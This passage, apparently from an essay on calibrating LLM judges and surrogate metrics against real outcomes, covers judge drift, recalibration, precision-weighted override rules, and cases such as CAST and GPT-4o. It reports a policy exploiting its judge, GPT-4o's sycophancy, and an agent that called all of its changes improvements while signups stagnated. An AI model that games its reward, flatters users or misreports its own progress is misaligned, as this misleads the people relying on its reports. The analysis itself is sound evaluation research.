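Li tested the method on assistant replies and on Reddit summaries, with 60 runs per condition. When a newer, slightly more lenient Gemini model replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on replies and in 50 on summaries, using 200 anchors and rescoring one after every five replies. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 replies, it detected the change in only 4. The method never attributed the change to the system in these runs, partly because its second monitor detects only falling scores. Instructions to score more strictly were a harder test because they made the assistant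 appear worse. With a window of 300 replies, the method correctly attributed the lower scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on replies and in all 120 on summaries.

Anchors can go out of date. If the company changes its refund policy, a reply that was right becomes wrong, and a good judge's verdict will no longer match the old label. When the judge and the assistant change together, a company following the rule attributes the change only to the judge, so it may not notice a real decline in the assistant until it has dealt with the judge.

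Anchors also don't reveal when a policy learns to exploit an unchanged judge, because the judge still scores the old replies exactly as before. The company needs new audits to detect this.

| What happened | Judge's gap on the anchors | Average error on new audits |
|---|---|---|
| The judge became more lenient | Moves | Moves |
| The policy learned to exploit the judge | Steady | Moves |
| Replies got worse and the judge noticed | Steady | Steady |

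### What recalibration recovers

Once the company knows that the judge has drifted, it can refit the map or rewrite the judge's instructions. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used a program to revise a judge's scoring instructions so that its scores would agree with the known outcomes of customer-service tasks. The share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% with generic instructions to 11.5%, a difference of three attempts. The improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant.

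Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions as feedback arrived. The judge rated 500 turns of online-shopping conversations from 1 to 5, and the typical ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. The researchers compared each method's error with that of a judge whose instructions never changed. The figures below come from streams that began with low ratings.

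| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rewriting the scoring criteria | 54% less error | 8% more error | 32% less error |
| Gemma 4, rewriting the scoring criteria | 59% less error | 11% more error | 39% less error |
| Gemma 4, choosing new worked examples | 40% less error | 40% less error | 32% less error |

All 12 combinations of judge and method ended with less error than the unchanged judge, but for most of them the advantage was smaller than before the change. The rewritten criteria helped most before the change and did harm just after it, probably because they had become too specific to the earlier conversations. The researchers say their experiments don't establish this cause.

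Recalibrating as soon as errors rose worked better than keeping to a schedule. In one comparison, the average error was 0.47 when a poor run of 20 ratings triggered a rewrite, and 0.53 with the schedule. But every rating in that comparison came with an immediate and correct human score. With calls made after 30 days, the company would not see the first errors until a month after the change. Until then, it would be relying on a judge that might be worse than one it had never recalibrated.

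### Optimising against the corrected score

After correcting its estimate from 80% to 71%, the company may want to train the assistant on corrected scores. The average-error correction doesn't change this training, because it subtracts the same 9 points from every reply's score. An isotonic map based on the score alone doesn't help much either, because it never ranks a lower-scoring draft above a higher-scoring one, so best-of-n can send the same drafts as before.

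A map that also uses length can change which reply is chosen. If audits show that long replies solve fewer problems than their scores suggest, the corrected score will favour shorter ones, and the first round of training may bring a real improvement. But the map corrects only for errors that showed up in the old policy's replies. If the judge also overrates firm reassurance, and the old policy seldom offered any, the audits will contain almost no evidence of that error. Training will then favour reassurance, as it once favoured length. The map also has no data above the highest audited score, and optimisation tends to push the policy into that range.

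One workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues an example from online platforms. A team finds that users' activity on day 7 predicts their activity on day 60, so it sends them a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

Optimising against a surrogate index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers to target, judging them by revenue over 18 months. A rule trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice, but one trained on a surrogate index did well. Sigerson and colleagues add that the surrogate-index rule gave similar results to a rule trained on the true 18-month revenue, but that this comparison had little statistical power. Choosing whom to target also gives far fewer ways to exploit an index than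 writing free text does.

The company therefore has to treat each newly trained assistant as unaudited. The 71% applies only to the assistant that wrote the audited replies. The next one needs its own random sample and 30-day wait, just as retraining a judge needs fresh labels on the current policy's outputs. Reusing the audits that shaped the corrected score would hide the errors in that score that the new assistant had learned to exploit. If the company audits several assistants and keeps the best, its result will be too high by chance, as with reused test messages, so that assistant needs another sample.

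## Deciding when outcomes should override the surrogate

Even a well-calibrated judge's predictions will sometimes differ from the outcomes. Suppose the judge predicts that a new version of a company's assistant will raise the share of problems solved by 3 percentage points. The company gives the new version to 5,000 customers and the old one to another 5,000, and after 30 days the new version's share is 2 points lower than the old one's. The prediction and the trial are both evidence about the true effect of the change, so the company can combine them and give more weight to the more reliable one.

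The usual weight is an estimate's precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its typical error:

combined estimate = (prediction/s² + outcome/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

Here s is the typical error of the surrogate's past predictions and t is the standard error of the outcomes. If the judge has typically been wrong by 2 points and the trial has a standard error of 1 point, the result is

(3/4 − 2/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = −1.

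The combined estimate is a loss of 1 point, so the company withdraws the change. The estimate has a standard error of 1/√1.25, or 0.89 points, which leaves about a 13% chance that the change was an improvement.

This weighted average has the smallest expected error of any, provided that the two errors are independent and neither estimate is biased. A judge's predictions are often biased. If the team picked the new version because it scored highest among many candidates, the optimizer's curse makes the prediction too high, and the company should shrink it before averaging it with the trial result. The company also has to separate the judge's errors from the noise in past trials. If predicted and measured effects have typically differed by 2.24 points, and each trial had a standard error of 1 point, the judge's own error is √(2.24² − 1²), or about 2 points.

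### A designed reward as evidence of what its designer wanted

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an AI system should treat its reward function as an observation of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

P(surrogate | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the surrogate produces in training)

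β measures how well the designer chooses a surrogate reward. At β = 0 the designer picks at random, so the choice gives no information about the true reward. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the surrogate that the designer chose. The exact calculation is usually too hard, because it requires working out what every other surrogate would have led to. One approximation treats the surrogate as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment.

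If two possible true rewards favour the same behaviour in training, the surrogate can't show which one the designer had in mind, even if they differ elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that must reach a target while keeping off the grass. The designer writes the reward for a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, forgetting that lava exists. The robot then faces a map that is 5% lava. If it takes its reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava, because the reward gives lava an arbitrary value. If it instead reasons about what the designer meant, it finds that a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original map. It then samples possible true rewards, plans for the worst of them, and goes round the lava.

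This worked reliably when the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain, but less well when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. The robot's caution would also make it avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expected that using this uncertainty well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

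The company should set s according to how closely the new replies resemble those its staff compared. Suppose the judge predicts a gain of 3 points, but a trial shows a loss of 0.5, with a standard error of 1. If the replies are similar and s is 2, the combined estimate is a gain of 0.2 points. If the staff never saw replies of that kind and s is 6, the combined estimate is a loss of 0.4 points.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several surrogates. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot treats them all as observations of one true reward. But the robot plans with the average of the possible rewards, which ignores how uncertain it is about the true one.

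### Mistaking the measure for the goal

People also lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler named this "surrogation" in 2012. A manager responsible for raising customer satisfaction, for example, may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. In the rule, this amounts to setting s to zero, so no outcome can outweigh the surrogate.

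Paying managers by the measure makes surrogation worse, but surrogation persists when the payments stop, and later research found it in managers who had only seen the measure. Paying managers on several measures of the same strategy reduces it, as does letting them help choose the strategy. Including them in the discussion without giving them a say in the choice does not seem to have the same effect. The company might therefore avoid letting a team decide on a withdrawal if its bonus depends on the judge's score.

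Surrogation means mistaking a measure for the thing it stands for. But someone who knows that a measure is only a proxy may still choose to maximise it. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines when this does harm. In Neth's example, people care about the sum of x and y but can measure only x. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The highest possible total is 6.64, with x and y both at 3.32. Maximising x alone gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25.

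| Starting point | Total at the start | Total after maximising x |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

Pursuing the proxy is harmful from the first starting point and slightly beneficial from the second. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for unlimited harm holds in both cases, so Neth considers it too weak to explain when proxies fail. It is also too strong, because it excludes any true objective with a limit to how bad things can get.

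Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. Some feature that the proxy omits must currently be above its minimum, and every state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present one. If this holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. I find this more useful for the company than the original condition because the company can check it for a particular feature. If the judge ignores accuracy, for example, an assistant with no accuracy would clearly be worse than today's, however polite and complete its replies. However, the result doesn't establish how soon the harm begins.

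In the example, maximising x instead of the true sum loses about 2.4 (6.64 − 4.25), so measuring y as well is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

Neth's most practical remedy is to optimise the proxy until the true objective starts to fall, then stop and build a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the true objective is rising or falling, but Neth warns that even this can be hard to see. Effects may arrive late, and something else may have caused the fall. The company's trial addresses the second difficulty, because anything else that happens that month affects both groups of customers.

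### When outcomes should not win

The precision rule already gives small trials less weight against the surrogate. With 1,000 customers in each group instead of 5,000, the same loss of 2 points has a standard error of about 2.24, and the combined estimate becomes a gain of 0.8 points. It becomes a loss only above about 1,900 customers per group. A company that withdrew every change after a disappointing first result would mostly be reacting to chance.

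Missing cases are more dangerous, because the standard error doesn't account for them. Suppose the company can't reach 10% of the customers in each group, and among the rest the new version solved 60% of problems and the old one 62%. Depending on the missing customers' outcomes, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 8.2. Those extremes are unlikely, but customers who have given up may well be harder to reach. If so, a new version that makes more customers give up would look better than it is.

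*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial that shows how misleading a surrogate can be. The investigators gave lorcainide, a drug against irregular heartbeats, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Only 58 of the 95 patients were available for heart recordings in the sixth week. Of these, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But by then 9 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent and that their study was not designed to evaluate its effect on survival. The difference in death rates was 17 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so even this small trial gave strong reason for alarm.

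Outcomes can also be partial. The company's 30-day record is partial if it counts a case as solved when the customer gave up. OpenAI said in its first statement on the April 2025 GPT-4o update that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). A partial outcome needs a larger t to cover the gap between what it records and the true objective, and a bigger sample does not reduce that gap.

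Delay adds more error, because the outcomes describe the month in which the company sent the replies. If its products change so fast that the effect being measured typically shifts by 1.5 points in a month, t rises from 1 to √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8. The combined estimate in the original example is then a gain of 0.2, so the company should run a fresh trial before withdrawing anything.

### Overriding, recalibrating and replacing

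Withdrawing one change does not alter the judge. Whether the judge also needs correcting depends on the pattern of its errors over several trials.

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| One bad result, after predictions that were mostly sound | Override this decision and keep the judge |
| Predictions too high by a similar amount each time, but better changes still score higher | Recalibrate the judge's scores |
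| Worse changes score higher, or the labels record the wrong thing | Replace the judge or its labels |

In the original example, the prediction and the trial differ by 5 points. Given their errors of 2 points and 1 point, the typical gap should be √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24 points, and a gap of 5 or more should occur only about 2.5% of the time. One such gap justifies checking the judge and the trial, and a second would be a good reason to recalibrate.

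A surrogate can be well calibrated and still need replacing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted medical costs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so a check against costs would have found little to correct.

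The result was very different when the score was checked against health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, partly because they faced more barriers to getting it. In a simulation without the gap in health, the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

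Doctors could depart from the algorithm in individual cases, but this changed little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selection by predicted number of active chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. Many administrative factors also affected enrolment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the doctors' judgement. But the small difference suggests that case-by-case overrides are a poor remedy for a fault that affects every score.

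Changing the label worked much better. The researchers trained three new predictors in the same way on different labels:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

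The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index of predicted health and cost, keeping the model's inputs and training method the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. A count of diagnosed conditions is still a surrogate for health, since people who see doctors less may get fewer diagnoses. However, blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

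### A heart drug that improved the surrogate

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, the outcome should have won under almost any weighting. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats would prevent sudden death. The trial gave the surrogate every advantage, because it randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had already been able to suppress. Of those assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos, 63 of 755 died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo over an average of 10 months, according to Journal Watch (1991). The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the causes:

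| Cause of death | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

In CAST, the death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, a difference of 4.8 percentage points with a standard error of 1.2. Suppose a doctor had expected the drugs to halve deaths, a benefit of about 1.75 points, and that such predictions were typically off by 2 points. Combining that prediction with the trial result still gives an estimate of about 3 extra deaths per 100 patients. The prediction would have outweighed the trial only if its typical error had been below about 0.7 points. That much confidence would have required a long record of trials showing that suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives, which was the question CAST was set up to test.

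Other early measures would not have revealed the harm. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal events. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990) notes that the harm had not shown up in earlier records of more than 3,000 patients who took these drugs either. Heart patients often die of heart disease, so it is hard to tell which deaths a drug has caused without a comparison group. The company would have the same problem if it gave a new assistant to everyone at once and watched the total.

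### Good metrics against testers' doubts

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a harder case because the only evidence against its good metrics was that some expert testers felt vaguely uneasy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the testers had not explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

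The precision rule would have led to the same mistake if OpenAI had counted only sampling error. In an invented example, a large trial finds that users prefer the new model by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.1, while the testers' impression amounts to a loss of 2 points, with a standard error of 2. The trial then has 400 times the weight of the testers' impression, and the combined estimate is a gain of almost 2 points. But if users' approval typically differs from real benefit by 3 points, the trial's error is about 3, and the combined estimate is a loss of 0.8 points. The testers' doubts matter more in this second calculation because the testers were looking for something the trial did not measure.

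The weight such doubts deserve depends on how often the testers' earlier doubts proved right. If they had felt uneasy about many earlier updates that turned out well, launching would have been more defensible than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI did not report that record. It could have delayed the launch and built a test for whatever was troubling the testers, which would have been less drastic than cancelling.

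The override was quick once the update was out. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also changed how it makes these decisions. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions and the user trials look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for interested users, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, it had also promised to refine its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy. The rollback overrode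 one launch decision, while the new tests and training changes were attempts to repair the surrogates behind that decision. One of these surrogates was the reward based on users' ratings, which OpenAI believed had helped to weaken the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

### Agents that judge their own progress

AI agents that work for weeks without supervision face this choice at every step, because each change has to be judged as progress or not. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a consumer web service whose agent judged its own work for about six weeks. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The operators then had a separate program judge the work from real-world records and write a rejection when those records showed no change. The agent had to read the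 rejection before starting its next cycle, and it soon switched from writing analyses to releasing changes.

One deployment can't establish the cause, so Park and Choi ran a controlled test. An agent edited a website to increase signups from simulated users on a network it could not reach. In each run it made six changes, and one of three evaluators decided which to keep. The first accepted the agent's own account. The second was a stronger model that read the full text of every file and was told to reject by default. The third accepted a change only if signups rose. Each evaluator judged three runs, which began with an average of 33 signups.

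| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes it accepted | Helpful changes it accepted | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100 | 87 |
| Measured signups | 0% | 100% | 113 | 113 |

The agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, but 56% of them did not raise signups. The third evaluator's figures of 0% and 100% follow from its rule, but the stronger model's result is informative. It erred in both directions, so making it stricter would not have solved the problem. On a second task, where the evaluator could check success by reading the files, the same model made no mistakes. On the first task, it lacked information about how users respond.

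An early record can mislead. In one run, the agent's first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104, and its own account was right each time. The next three, which included a testimonial and other standard marketing devices, lowered them to 91. Once the obvious improvements have been made, a plausible change is much less likely to be a good one. The company should therefore estimate the judge's error from recent trials.

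Accepting a change only when signups rose suited this test because the simulated users responded immediately and without noise. The precision rule would also give noiseless outcomes all the weight. But with a standard error of 1 point, a change that truly adds 1 point will appear to reduce signups 16% of the time, and with a standard error of 2 points, 31% of the time. Requiring a rise would also block routine maintenance, which brings no immediate improvement.

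Signups were also only a partial outcome. When the agent removed the step that verified users' email addresses, signups rose and the outcome-based rule counted this as an improvement. The stronger model rejected the change because it would bring in unverified accounts, and a real business might well have rejected it too. These were small pilot runs with one agent, and Park and Choi claim only the direction of the effect, not its size.

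### The cost of a wrong override and of a late one

In the original example, the company might be wrong to withdraw the new version, since it has a 13% chance of helping. Averaged over all the possibilities, withdrawing it would lose about 6 solved problems a month per 10,000 customers, compared with about 106 for keeping it. The decision is easy because the evidence is fairly strong and the company can reintroduce the change later.

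The smaller trial, with 1,000 customers in each group, is less clear. Its combined estimate was a gain of 0.8 points, with a 30% chance of harm. If a lost point matters as much as a gained one, the company should keep the change. If the harm is hard to undo, so that a lost point matters more than about four times as much as a gained one, it should withdraw the change and collect more outcomes. It can also limit the new version to a small share of customers in the meantime, which reduces the possible harm while the trial continues.

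Acting late did harm in both real cases. The drugs tested in CAST caused about one extra death for every 21 patients over 10 months, and doctors who prescribed them without a comparison group could not detect it. OpenAI reacted within days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A harm that spreads this fast justifies acting on weaker evidence, particularly when the previous version is ready to restore.

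A justified override can also be applied too widely. CAST enrolled people between 6 days and 2 years after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors went on to apply its result to patients with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, without direct evidence. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) adds that guidelines extended the warning to related drugs that CAST had not tested, and that later trials excluded these patients, so evidence that might have corrected the guidelines was never collected. Neither point shows that the drugs are safe for those patients. But even a harmful treatment produces a record of outcomes while it is in use, and withdrawing it ends that record. If the company withdraws a style of reply because it failed with billing questions, it should keep testing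 that style on a few repair questions to learn whether it fails there too.
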